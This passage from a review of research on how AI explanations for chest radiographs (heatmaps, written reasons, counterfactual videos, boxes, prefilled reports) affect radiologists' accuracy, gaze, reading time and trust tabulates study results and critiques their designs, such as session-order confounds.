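| **AI right** | May put the reader off a correct finding | Supports a correct finding |
| **AI wrong** | May expose the error | Makes the error more convincing |

Participants did best when the quality of the explanation matched the advice, with a good explanation for a right finding or a poor one for a wrong finding. Judging from the published figures, they were then correct about 84% of the time with both text and heatmap, 79% with the heatmap alone, 77% with no explanation and 76.5% with text alone. The advantage of showing both remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When quality and advice did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with the heatmap (p < 0.05) and by 3.9 points with both (p = 0.06), and Kayser and colleagues conclude that readers would generally have been better off with no explanation.

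Heatmaps seem to help readers catch errors mainly when the heatmaps are visibly wrong. When participants correctly rejected a wrong finding, they rated less accurate heatmaps as more useful. A red patch in an irrelevant place is easier to recognise as a mistake than a poor written explanation, which still reads like a radiology report. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants with written reasons did 6.6 points better than those with a heatmap, because the poor text dissuaded fewer of them from accepting the correct finding.

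If this is correct, better explanations aren't always safer. A model that described every radiograph accurately but sometimes drew the wrong conclusion would give readers few clues to its errors. A hospital also can't limit good explanations to the cases where the advice is right, so the 84% comes from a favourable set of cases and is not what a physician could expect in practice.

Another problem is that the researchers sorted each display's cases by the ratings for that display, so the images with good heatmaps were not the same as the images with good text. Some of the differences between displays in these four situations may come from the images. The simpler comparison of all wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because the same images rotated through all four displays.

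The three radiologists behind the reference standard agreed only moderately about which findings were present (pairwise kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.45 and 0.50), even after the researchers had excluded the most disputed cases. A participant who rejected a finding counted as correct may therefore sometimes have agreed with one of the radiologists. This adds noise to every display equally, so it is more likely to hide a difference between displays than to create one.

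### Longer reasons from a language model

Kayser's model generated text in the style of a radiology report. Large language models can generate much longer arguments for a diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats of output from these models on 101 radiologists in the United States. Each read 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles. The images were CT and MRI scans, not chest radiographs, and none of the displays marked a region. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about how written reasons would affect a physician reading a chest X-ray.

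One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. A range in the table means the rate depended on whether the explanation itself was correct.

| | Diagnosis only | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
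|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for its first choice | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the only significant gain over no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points), and it beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points (P = 0.040). But the groups did not get the same advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right in that format, compared with 15 for the diagnosis alone. With so few cases, turning one wrong diagnosis into a right one could by itself raise radiologists' average accuracy by as much as 4.5 points, since they followed a right diagnosis about 90% of the time.

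Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 compared with the diagnosis alone (P = 0.016). When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. They argue that this second analysis excludes the cases in which the AI made the most difference. That may be true, but the formats also differed in correctness on those cases.

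They also conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. The bottom row of the table supports this only when reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. Its apparent advantage was in getting them to accept correct advice, much as with marks on chest radiographs.

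The list of five did surprisingly badly, given that considering several diagnoses is standard medical practice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes physicians less likely to think of diagnoses that aren't on it. The list was also wrong more often and on different cases, so the 63–80% doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

Text explanations made participants follow wrong advice more often in Kayser's experiment but not in Spitzer's. Any of several differences between the experiments could explain this, and so could chance. Kayser's participants were less expert, and they only had to agree or disagree with one proposed finding, whereas Spitzer's radiologists had to type their own diagnosis. The explanations in Spitzer's experiment were also much longer, at nearly 190 words on average, which gave the radiologists more claims to check against the case.

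### Images altered to change the prediction

Another kind of explanation alters the radiograph until the AI's prediction changes. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) turn the patient's image into a short looping video in which the feature behind the prediction fades away. If the AI predicted an enlarged heart, the heart should shrink. Researchers call the altered image a *counterfactual* because it shows how the radiograph would look if the AI had not found the abnormality.

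The method needs an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. An encoder compresses the radiograph into a list of numbers, z, and a decoder, D, turns such a list back into an image. It also needs the classifier, f, whose prediction the video is meant to explain. The software calculates how the prediction would change if each number in the list rose slightly, shifts all the numbers accordingly, and decodes the result:

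z_λ = z + λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z

new image = D(z_λ)

Suppose the list had only two numbers, 3 and 1, and the gradients were 0.2 and −0.1. With λ = −5, the new list is 3 − 1 = 2 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the decoder generates the corresponding radiograph. A negative λ lowers the prediction and a positive one raises it. Repeating this for a series of λ values produces the frames of the video.

Changing the image through the decoder keeps it looking like a radiograph. Changing the pixels directly would be simpler, but a classifier can reverse its prediction after changes too small for a person to see. However, the video can show only what the decoder can reproduce, so it will omit any fine detail that the autoencoder loses, even if the classifier relied on it.

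Cohen and colleagues tested the videos on two radiologists, one of whom appears to be a co-author. The radiologists rated their confidence in 240 positive predictions, half of them false, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each rated every prediction twice, once with three standard heatmaps and once with the video and a heatmap made from it. A good explanation should raise confidence in true predictions and lower it in false ones.

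With the video, confidence in true predictions rose by 0.15 points (p = 0.01). Confidence in false predictions also rose, by 0.04 points, although this could easily be chance (p = 0.57). The gap between them grew by 0.11 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.29 if the ratings are treated as independent, so the experiment doesn't establish that the videos helped the radiologists tell true predictions from false ones. It also measured confidence in the AI, not whether the radiologists reached the right diagnosis.

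*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) briefly reports the same experiment and is not a replication. It identifies masses and atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung) as the most promising of the six findings. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 points when the prediction was true and fell by 0.15 when it was false. For atelectasis, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. The real effects are probably smaller, because these are the best two results out of six and each is based on 20 true and 20 false predictions.

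The mass cases do include a convincing example of a video exposing an error. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin to deliver drugs, for a mass. In the video the port shrank, which made the mistake obvious. A heatmap would have highlighted the same spot, but a reader might not have known whether the AI was responding to the port or to something behind it.

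Cohen's radiologists also suspected that the classifier sometimes reported a pneumothorax because the image showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. That is useful to know about the classifier, but it doesn't show whether a particular patient still has a pneumothorax. The classifier's input images were only 224 × 224 pixels, probably too coarse to show the thin edge of a partly collapsed lung.

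### What readers prefer

Eight of Tang's ten radiologists preferred the full display with text, score and overlay, although plain text was the only version that significantly improved their performance. On average, Kayser's participants ranked written reasons first and heatmaps last, below having no explanation. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written reasons, although the two were equally accurate.

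| | Most preferred display | Display with the best results |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Outline and heatmap together (3 of 5 trainees) | Outline and heatmap together |
| Tang and colleagues | Text, score and overlay (8 of 10 radiologists) | Text alone |
| Kayser and colleagues | Written reasons | No overall difference, but written reasons were worst when the AI was wrong |

This mismatch isn't very surprising. Readers can tell whether a display is convenient, saves them a search and makes the AI seem to have a reason for its advice, but they can't sense how often they themselves are wrong. An overlay makes a false alarm as quick to find as a real nodule, so a radiologist who doesn't learn which one it was will remember only that the overlay saved time.

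Preferences still have some value as evidence. In Kayser's experiment, participants rated explanations as more useful on cases they got right than on cases they got wrong. This link was about equally strong for every display, but too weak to show which display was best. Tang's gap between preference and performance also depends on imprecise estimates for the two richer displays, so the radiologists' favourite may have performed better than it appears.

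Preferences also vary by job. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, a 2023 survey about AI for chest radiographs, 59% of clinicians preferred a colour heatmap, while 69% of radiologists preferred a greyscale one. The radiologists' percentages are consistent with a group of only 13 people, so the difference may not mean much. But some radiologists have a practical reason to prefer grey, because they work on greyscale monitors, where a red patch would look much like a blue one. Hong's outline would still be legible on those monitors.

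Hong's trainees liked the combined display best overall and had their highest sensitivity with it, but they also rated it the most tiring to look at. A test with a fixed set of images may not show how fatigue affects readers over a long day. Hong and colleagues suggest that a crowded overlay could become a burden in practice, when radiologists have many radiographs to read in limited time.

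## Where readers look and how long they take

An eye tracker records where on the screen a person is looking and for how long. Researchers can use it to partly distinguish between radiologists who missed a lesion because they never looked at it and those who looked but decided it was harmless, which an accuracy score can't do. The most detailed recordings for boxes on chest radiographs come from only three radiologists. These recordings suggest that a correct box leads readers to look at a lesion sooner, and that readers differ greatly in what they do when the box is wrong or missing.

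### What an eye tracker records

Cameras follow the pupil and the reflection of a light on the cornea, and software converts these into a position on the screen. The eyes don't sweep smoothly over a radiograph. They rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, which is a *fixation*, and then jump to another. The jump is a *saccade*, and people take in very little during it. From these records, researchers calculate several measures:

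- time to first fixation, which is how long the gaze takes to reach the lesion
- dwell time, which is how long the gaze stays on the lesion in total
- lung coverage, which is the share of the lung area that the reader has looked at

Measured coverage depends heavily on how it is defined. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, divided the lungs into squares 50 pixels wide and measured the share that the gaze path crossed, with a 50-pixel margin around the path. This definition is generous because it includes squares that the eyes only jumped over. Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *GazeRIB*, counted only the area around fixations, as a share of the whole image, so their figure of about 20% for a single unaided reading isn't comparable with coverage in the first study.

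Radiologists look unevenly at radiographs even without AI, so low coverage isn't always a fault. In *Seeing through experts' eyes*, five radiologists read the same 41 radiographs and spent the most time on the lungs and heart and less on the edges. Covering more of the image also doesn't guarantee detection, because a radiologist can look at a nodule without recognising it. Kittisut and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment on lung nodules that used fixations to identify these recognition errors as well as search errors, in which the eyes never reach the nodule.

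### Checking the claim or neglecting the rest of the image

One common view is that a mark lets the radiologist verify the AI's claim quickly. The radiologist goes straight to the mark, decides whether the marked area contains a lesion, and then searches the rest of the image as usual. Another common view is that the mark draws the radiologist's attention away from everything outside it.

Both accounts predict that readers will reach a correctly marked lesion sooner, so a shorter time to first fixation can't decide between them. They differ in what they predict when the AI is wrong:

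| | Checking account | Attention account |
|---|---|---|
| Box on a harmless structure | The reader looks, rejects it and loses a few seconds | The reader lingers on the box and searches less elsewhere |
| Missed lesion, no box on the image | Little change, or a small gain from effort saved on other images | The reader takes the blank image as an all-clear and searches less |
| Missed lesion, box somewhere else | The reader rejects the box and keeps searching | The reader is very likely to miss the lesion |

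The best test is a case where the AI misses a lesion and draws a box elsewhere, because the box gives the reader a specific reason to look away from the lesion. The idea that readers check what is inside the box also assumes that they can tell a lesion from harmless anatomy.

### Three radiologists, first with boxes and then without

Matsumoto's team used 180 chest radiographs from VinDr-CXR, 120 with a single nodule or mass and 60 with neither. They added boxes to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists these figures. The correct boxes came from the dataset's annotations. A radiologist placed the false ones on structures commonly mistaken for lesions, such as overlapping ribs and nipple shadows.

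Three radiologists, with 11, 5 and 1 years of experience, read every image with the boxes on screen from the start. At least two weeks later, they read the same images in a new order without AI. The main analysis covers the 96 lesions with a correct box, excluding readings in which the tracker lost the eyes for half the time or more. Each pair of figures in this table gives the median without boxes and then with them:

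| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Average change with boxes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the lesion (s) | 1.9, 1.0 | 2.7, 1.8 | 1.4, 0.7 | −1.3 (−2.1 to −0.5) |
| Dwell time on the lesion (s) | 1.2, 2.2 | 0.4, 1.1 | 1.3, 3.3 | +1.3 (0.6 to 1.9) |
| Lung coverage (%) | 68.0, 85.5 | 46.8, 52.9 | 62.4, 73.9 | +10.5 (8.6 to 12.4) |
| Total reading time (s) | 10.2, 14.6 | 4.4, 5.2 | 8.6, 13.2 | +4.9 (3.3 to 6.5) |

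Matsumoto and colleagues call this a "find fast, verify thoroughly" pattern. At first sight it supports the checking explanation and contradicts the attention explanation, because the radiologists looked at more of the lungs when they were shown boxes.

However, the session with boxes always came first. By the second session, the radiologists knew the software and had seen every image, so they would probably have read faster and searched less even if the boxes had stayed. Order alone could therefore explain the longer readings, longer dwell times and higher coverage with boxes. It can't easily explain the time to reach the lesion, because practice and memory should have made the radiologists quicker in the second session, and they were slower. This makes the 1.3 seconds the best-supported result in the table, and the true effect may be larger.

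The other images help to show how much of the extra time came from order. This table gives median reading times in seconds, again without boxes and then with them. (The session labels in the paper's appendix are reversed relative to its main table, and these figures follow the main table.)

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, correct box | 10.2, 14.6 | 4.4, 5.2 | 8.6, 13.2 |
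| Lesion, no box | 13.4, 21.4 | 5.0, 11.7 | 8.5, 22.7 |
| No lesion, false box | 12.2, 21.6 | 11.7, 9.3 | 10.1, 20.9 |
| No lesion, no box | 10.4, 17.6 | 16.8, 4.1 | 9.9, 18.5 |

Radiologists 1 and 3 took longer in the first session on every kind of image, including those without a box. They took 7 to 9 seconds longer on healthy images without a box, but only 4 to 5 seconds longer on correctly marked lesions. Examining boxes therefore can't be the main reason for the extra time. More likely, they were slower in the first session whatever was on the screen, and a correct box saved them a few seconds. They may also have searched images without a box more carefully because they knew that the AI missed a fifth of lesions.

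A false box seems to have slowed each reader by about two seconds compared with a healthy image with no box, which is roughly what we would expect if readers were checking the boxes. But each reader's median for false boxes comes from only about 11 images, so this is weak support for that explanation.

### When the boxes were wrong

Matsumoto's team did not test the effect of wrong boxes on accuracy, but their published percentages convert into counts. Each pair below is the number of images the radiologist got right without boxes and then with them:

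| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, correct box (96) | 67, 80 | 79, 95 | 61, 82 |
| Lesion, no box (12) | 7, 8 | 8, 2 | 5, 7 |
| Lesion, box somewhere else (12) | 7, 9 | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |
| No lesion, false box (12) | 12, 11 | 7, 2 | 12, 10 |
| No lesion, no box (48) | 45, 35 | 31, 47 | 46, 42 |

The paper does not report accuracy separately for lesions with a box somewhere else. The counts for those lesions come from subtracting the other two groups from each radiologist's total.

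Radiologists 1 and 3 behaved much as the checking explanation predicts. Each accepted only one of the 12 false boxes on healthy images. Of the lesions the AI missed, they found at least as many as they did without AI, even when a box elsewhere could have distracted them. They called more healthy images abnormal in the session with boxes, but the increase also occurred on images with no box. Radiologist 1 made 13 errors on the 48 healthy images with no box, compared with 3 in the session without AI, so the false boxes can't be the cause. Both radiologists were more willing to report a lesion in the session with boxes, which came first, perhaps because the task was new to them.

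Radiologist 2 agreed with the AI on 95% of the images, excluding those where the AI missed a lesion and marked another place. On the excluded images, this radiologist found none of the 12 lesions with the AI, but found 8 of them in the later session without it. The radiologist did worse with the AI on these images, as the attention account predicts, and the difference is too large to dismiss as chance in this reader.

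The gaze data are evidence against the explanation that Radiologist 2 missed lesions by not searching, since time and coverage should then have fallen. On lesions with no box, Radiologist 2 looked for longer with the AI than without it (11.7 seconds against 5.0) and covered more of the lungs (61.6% against 41.4%), yet reported only 2 of the 12 lesions instead of 8. Radiologist 2 may have noticed something, hesitated, and deferred to the AI because it had drawn no box, in which case a wider search would not have helped. Dwell time on the missed lesions could settle this, but Matsumoto and colleagues published it only for the correctly marked ones. They also published no separate gaze data for lesions where the AI had drawn a box elsewhere, which would have been the most informative.

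The one clear sign of reduced search came from Radiologist 2, who took 4.1 seconds instead of 16.8 on healthy images without a box and covered 50.5% of the lungs instead of 58.3%. Radiologist 2 seems to have taken the lack of a box to mean that there was no lesion. That was correct for 48 of the 60 images without a box, but the AI had missed a lesion in the other 12. The words "no nodule" might well have had the same effect, so this isn't good evidence against marking locations.

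The experiment compares reading with boxes to reading without AI, so it can't isolate the effect of location. With only three readers, it also can't show how common readers like Radiologist 2 are. The proportion of radiologists who follow nearly every box could be one in three, which would be a serious problem for a hospital, or one in thirty, which would be a much smaller one.

### Narrower gaze in later sessions

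Kittisut's team reported gaze figures that seem to contradict Matsumoto's. When radiologists and residents read chest radiographs, the area around their fixations covered 10.3% of the image with AI and 20.6% without it. The order of the sessions could again explain this difference, which would otherwise look like strong support for the attention account.

The recordings come from *Observer performance and eye-tracking variations as a function of AI output format* (2025), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. Five radiologists and three residents graded the severity of lung disease on 80 radiographs. They read each image five times without AI, with at least three weeks between sessions, before reading it with each of four AI displays: a Grad-CAM heatmap, a severity label, a bar chart of probabilities, and the heatmap with the bar chart.

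Coverage was higher with AI in Matsumoto's experiment, where the AI came first, and lower with AI in the Emory recordings that Kittisut's team used, where it came last. Both results are consistent with people looking at less of an image the more often they have seen it. The 10.3% figure also combines displays with and without a heatmap, and all of them appeared beside the radiograph, so time spent looking at the AI's output was time away from the image. Kittisut and colleagues used the recordings to train image classifiers, not to measure the effect of AI on search, and they acknowledge that the AI may have influenced where the readers looked.

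Research on mammography suggests that a narrower search can sometimes be an improvement. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of radiologists reading screening mammograms with and without AI. According to a summary by Matsumoto's team, the radiologists spent more time on the lesions, looked at less of the breast, and were more accurate when they had AI. These results are averages, so the radiologists could still have done worse with AI on the cases where it was wrong.

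For chest radiographs, a fairer test would randomise which session comes first and include many more AI errors. A mammography experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows that including many errors is practical. It tracked the eye movements of ten readers on 60 cases, of which 14 were AI misses and 14 were false alarms. However, its AI session also came after the session without AI.

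### Reports that the AI has already filled in

An AI can also direct a radiologist's eyes without marking the image. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked where eight readers at a German university hospital looked as they reported on 35 bedside chest radiographs. Four were novices (two medical students and two residents early in their training), and four were residents who had completed their training in radiography. In the first session they typed free-text reports, in the second they filled in a template, and in the third they corrected a template that an AI had already filled in. The template covered a fixed list of findings, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around each lung.

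| | Free text | Empty template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per radiograph, novices | 114 s | 51 s | 31 s |
| Time per radiograph, experienced residents | 62 s | 24 s | 19 s |
| Fixation time on the radiograph, novices | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Fixation time on the radiograph, experienced residents | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |
| Agreement with experts (kappa), novices | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
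| Agreement with experts (kappa), experienced residents | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

In a study by Khoobi and colleagues, novices and experienced residents both agreed significantly more with the expert panel when the AI had filled in the template, but only the novices became significantly faster. No gaze measure differed significantly between the empty and prefilled templates. This is weak evidence that gaze stayed the same, because each group had only four readers and the researchers used a strict significance threshold of 0.01. The novices' fixation time on the radiograph fell by about half with the prefilled template, while the experienced residents' fixation time barely changed.

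If the drop among novices is real, it is somewhat concerning. The AI agreed with the experts better than any reader did (kappa 0.81), so novices could have improved their scores just by accepting more of its answers. But novices who spend less time on the image have less chance to notice when the AI is wrong. The published averages combine the AI's right and wrong entries, so we can't tell from them whether this happened. The prefilled template always came third, so some of the drop could also be due to familiarity with the images.

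The template itself narrowed the readers' search, even without AI. With either version, readers concentrated on the areas it asked about and tended to pay less attention to the tops of the lungs, a known blind spot, and to structures outside the lungs and heart. A fixed list of questions can apparently draw attention away from the rest of the image. Under the attention account, boxes have the same effect.

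### Time on the advice, per decision and per report

Reading times in this literature range from about 4 seconds to more than 5 minutes, largely because researchers start and stop timing at different points. Prinster and colleagues, who compared boxes with example images, timed only how long physicians considered the advice after viewing the radiograph. Senoner's team timed each decision, from seeing the image to answering yes or no. Khoobi's team timed the whole report, including the typing, as did Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*. Most of the researchers on that last paper work at NVIDIA, and they tested NVIDIA's own model.

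| | What the researchers timed | Comparison | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prinster and colleagues, right advice | Considering the advice | Example image against box | 22.7 s against 19.0 s |
| Prinster and colleagues, wrong advice | Considering the advice | Example image against box | 23.5 s against 19.6 s |
| Senoner and colleagues | One decision | Score against score with heatmap | 10.7 s against 10.3 s |
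| Gommers and colleagues (mammograms) | One reading | No AI against AI | 29.4 s against 30.8 s |
| Khoobi and colleagues | One report | Empty template against AI-filled template | 37 s against 25 s |
| Myronenko and colleagues, abnormal cases | One report | Dictation against AI reasoning and draft report | about 5.5 min against 2.5 min |

Physicians in Prinster's study spent about 17% less time on the advice when it came with a box than when it came with example images (regression coefficient −0.19 on a logarithmic scale, adjusted p = 0.01; e^−0.19 ≈ 0.83). As with accuracy, the difference could mean that boxes save time, that example images add time, or both, and looking at a second radiograph does take time.

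The physicians spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice, whichever explanation they saw. If they had been checking the boxes carefully, wrong advice should often have slowed them down, because the contents of the box wouldn't have matched the diagnosis. This is some evidence against the idea that they checked the boxes, although a reader can also check a box and reject the advice quickly.

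Faster decisions were less accurate in one case and more accurate in another. When the AI wrongly proposed pneumonia on the normal radiograph, physicians with a box took 16 seconds instead of 30 and were right less often. When it called the rib fracture a nodule, they took 18 seconds instead of 24 and were right more often.

Senoner's experiment is the only one in the table that isolates the effect of a mark. Radiologists with the heatmap took 10.29 seconds per image, and those without it took 10.71 (P = 0.348, one-sided). The published test statistic implies a 95% interval from about 2.5 seconds faster with the heatmap to 1.7 seconds slower. A modest effect in either direction is possible, but a slowdown of 4.9 seconds, as in Matsumoto's experiment, is very unlikely. This is another reason to think that much of Matsumoto's slowdown came from the order of the sessions or from having AI advice,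 rather than from the boxes.

The mammography result is similar. Reading times with and without AI differed by 1.4 seconds, which was not significant, according to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a trade summary of the work by Gommers and colleagues.

The time savings are much larger for whole reports, but they depend on what the researchers compare the AI with. Khoobi's readers saved 63 seconds per radiograph with the AI-filled template compared with free text. The empty template alone saved 51 seconds, so the AI added only 12. A hospital that already uses templates could expect only those 12 seconds. The result might differ where radiologists dictate their reports, because Khoobi's readers had to type.

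NVIDIA's figures combine the same two effects. Its model writes out its reasoning at length and then drafts a structured report. Two radiologists tested it on ten cases, two of them normal. They first dictated a report without AI. After a short distraction, they saw the same case with a list of the AI's findings, and after another distraction they saw it with the full reasoning and a draft report that they could copy and edit. The 2.5 minutes is therefore the time they took to check and edit a draft for a radiograph they had just read twice. They saved almost no time on the normal cases, which the researchers attribute to hospital systems that already start with a template for normal results. The halving of report time justifies a proper trial, but the developers ran this test themselves on a sample too small to estimate how much time a hospital would save.

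The radiologists said the plain list of findings saved them hardly any time, because after reading "pneumothorax" they still had to find it on the image and describe it. A box would have shown them where to look, but the test didn't include boxes.

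## What physicians say about trust and what they do

Many researchers ask physicians whether they trust an AI because this is easier than testing how they respond when the AI is wrong. The answers can be misleading. In Prinster's experiment, physicians who saw boxes and physicians who saw example images rated the advice similarly, but those who saw boxes scored higher on a behavioural measure called "simple trust", even when the advice was wrong. However, this score also rises when a display is quicker to read.

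### Four things that can pass for trust

Researchers use several measures to study trust:

- *Stated trust* is how much physicians say they trust the system, for example on a scale from 1 to 7.
- *Perceived usefulness* is how helpful they say the advice is, or whether they would use the system again.
- *Confidence in one's own diagnosis* is how sure they are of their final answer.
- *Behaviour* is what they do with the advice, such as following it, overruling it, or going back to the image to check.

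What physicians say about trusting an AI can easily differ from how they use its advice. A radiologist may find a heatmap useful because it saves searching, but not trust it. An emergency physician who distrusts the AI may follow it anyway for lack of a better idea. A physician may also become more confident because the AI made the same mistake they did.

A rise in any of the four is good only if it depends on whether the advice is right. Suppose physicians rate their trust in three invented displays from 1 to 7, and the AI is right three times out of four:

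| | Trust when the AI is right | Trust when the AI is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Label with display A | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Label with display B | 6 | 2 | 5.0 |

Physicians trust display A's errors as much as its correct advice, even though display A has the better averages. Display B is much safer, as long as physicians act on their doubts.

### How physicians rated ChestAId

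After each case in Prinster's study, physicians rated two statements from −2 to 2, that the recommendation from ChestAId, the fictional AI, was useful and that they would consult it again. The researchers added the two ratings to get a usefulness score from −4 to 4. Physicians also rated their confidence in their findings and diagnosis from 0% to 100%. None of the study's outcomes was a direct rating of trust in ChestAId.

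Usefulness scores were 0.35 points higher with boxes than with example images, but the difference was not significant (adjusted p = 0.37). The unadjusted p-value of 0.07 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.73, so physicians may have found boxes somewhat more useful or no more useful at all. Boxes had a tiny, non-significant effect on confidence in the diagnosis (β = 0.02, adjusted p = 0.90).

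Prinster and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation influenced physicians without their being aware of it, but their data can't establish this. Each physician saw only one type of explanation, so had nothing to compare it with, and a rating of usefulness doesn't measure whether someone knows what influenced them.

Whether the advice was right had a clearer effect. Radiologists rated right advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, while internal and emergency medicine physicians rated it 0.39 points more useful. The difference between the two groups was significant when tested directly (β = 0.84, adjusted p = 0.002), which is good evidence that radiologists' ratings better separated right from wrong advice.

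Prinster and colleagues suggest that radiologists were better at telling right advice from wrong, which is plausible. But physicians rated the advice after settling on a diagnosis, and someone who has just overruled the AI will naturally call its advice less useful. Ratings from physicians who followed the wrong advice would be more informative, because low ratings from them would mean they had doubts and followed it anyway.

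Physicians' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were correct. They gave the right diagnosis in 89% of readings with right advice and 25% with wrong advice, a difference of 64 points. Their confidence differed by only about 8 points (β = 0.08, assuming a scale from 0 to 1). A hospital therefore couldn't rely on misled physicians to feel unsure and ask a colleague.

### Simple trust

Prinster's team took the idea of simple trust from philosophy. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) defines simple trust as being willing to rely on a system and planning to do so without gathering or processing any more information about its capabilities. It distinguishes this from *reflective trust*, the belief that the system is trustworthy.

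A person can have either kind of trust without the other. An emergency physician with a full waiting room may accept the AI's diagnosis because there is no time to check it, without having any opinion about how good the AI is. A radiologist may believe the AI is excellent and still check every box it draws.

Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) describes Hatherley's argument that we can rely on an algorithm but not trust it, because we can trust only someone who can hold commitments and answer for breaking them. The definition by Ferrario and colleagues largely avoids this problem because it requires only reliance without further checking. It also doesn't treat simple trust as a fault. They consider a system trustworthy if there are good reasons to rely on it without checking.

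Prinster's team measured simple trust as the percentage by which a physician's final diagnosis aligned with the AI's advice, divided by the seconds spent considering that advice. Quick agreement gives a large positive score, quick disagreement gives a large negative one, and slow decisions of either kind give scores near zero.

| | Effect of boxes compared with example images | Adjusted p-value |
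|---|---|---|
| All advice | +1.32 | 0.048 |
| Right advice | +1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Wrong advice | +1.32 | 0.03 |

Boxes raised the score by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong, which Prinster and colleagues interpret as "reliance without verification". They argue that boxes can reduce under-reliance on right advice but may also increase over-reliance on wrong advice. If that is correct, boxes are more like display A than display B.

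### Less checking or faster reading?

If two readers both agree completely with the AI, but one takes 19 seconds and the other takes 23, the first scores 100/19 = 5.3 percent per second and the second scores 100/23 = 4.3. The faster reader therefore appears to trust the AI more. These times are close to the averages for boxes and example images in Prinster's study, so a display that is faster to read could raise the score by about a point without making anyone more likely to agree.

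Boxes should be faster because they "directly guide the physician to the area of concern", as Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, told RSNA, while an example image gives the physician a second radiograph to study. Physicians had also viewed the patient's radiograph before timing began. A physician who had already noticed the pneumonia could glance at a box around it and accept the diagnosis at once. The measure would count this as strong trust without verification, even though the physician had already looked at the radiograph.

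The published averages are enough for a rough estimate of how much speed matters. The calculation below treats every answer as either complete agreement (+100) or complete disagreement (−100), and every wrong diagnosis as a case where the physician overruled right advice or followed wrong advice. It then divides the average score by the average time.

| | Example image | Box | Difference | Difference if only the time had changed |
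|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 3.1 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Wrong advice | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

For correct advice, the estimated difference of 1.4 is close to the published 1.37. A little under half of the estimated difference comes from speed, and the rest comes from physicians agreeing more often, which the accuracy results already showed. For incorrect advice, more than half of the estimated difference comes from speed, and the rest depends on a 2.5-point difference in accuracy that could easily be due to chance.

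However, the estimate for wrong advice is only half of the published 1.32. One possible reason is that dividing by time gives quick answers much more weight. A physician who accepts the advice after 4 seconds scores 25, as much as ten physicians combined who accept it after 40 seconds. If boxes led a few physicians to accept wrong advice almost immediately, the average would rise a lot. Those physicians may have skipped checking, in which case the higher average would reflect a real problem. Another possibility is that physicians with example images rejected the wrong advice more often but made a different mistake, which the accuracy figures would not show.

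Several kinds of data would help to separate faster reading from less checking:

- How often physicians accepted the wrong advice. Comparing their choices to accept, modify or reject it would show directly whether boxes led to more over-reliance than example images did.
- How long physicians took when they overruled the AI. A display that is simply faster to read should speed up rejections too, while less checking should mainly speed up acceptances.
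- Whether physicians reopened the radiograph after seeing the advice. If those who saw boxes did so less often, that would suggest less checking, especially if they also hadn't looked inside the box.
- What happens when everyone has the same amount of time. Researchers could disable the buttons for the first 20 seconds. If physicians still followed wrong advice more often with boxes, speed couldn't be the explanation.

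Prinster's team has put its data online, so the first two checks may not need a new experiment.

The simple trust results are a reason to test boxes in more cases where the advice is wrong, but they don't yet show that physicians follow wrong advice more often when it comes with a box.

### What radiologists in Thailand want to see

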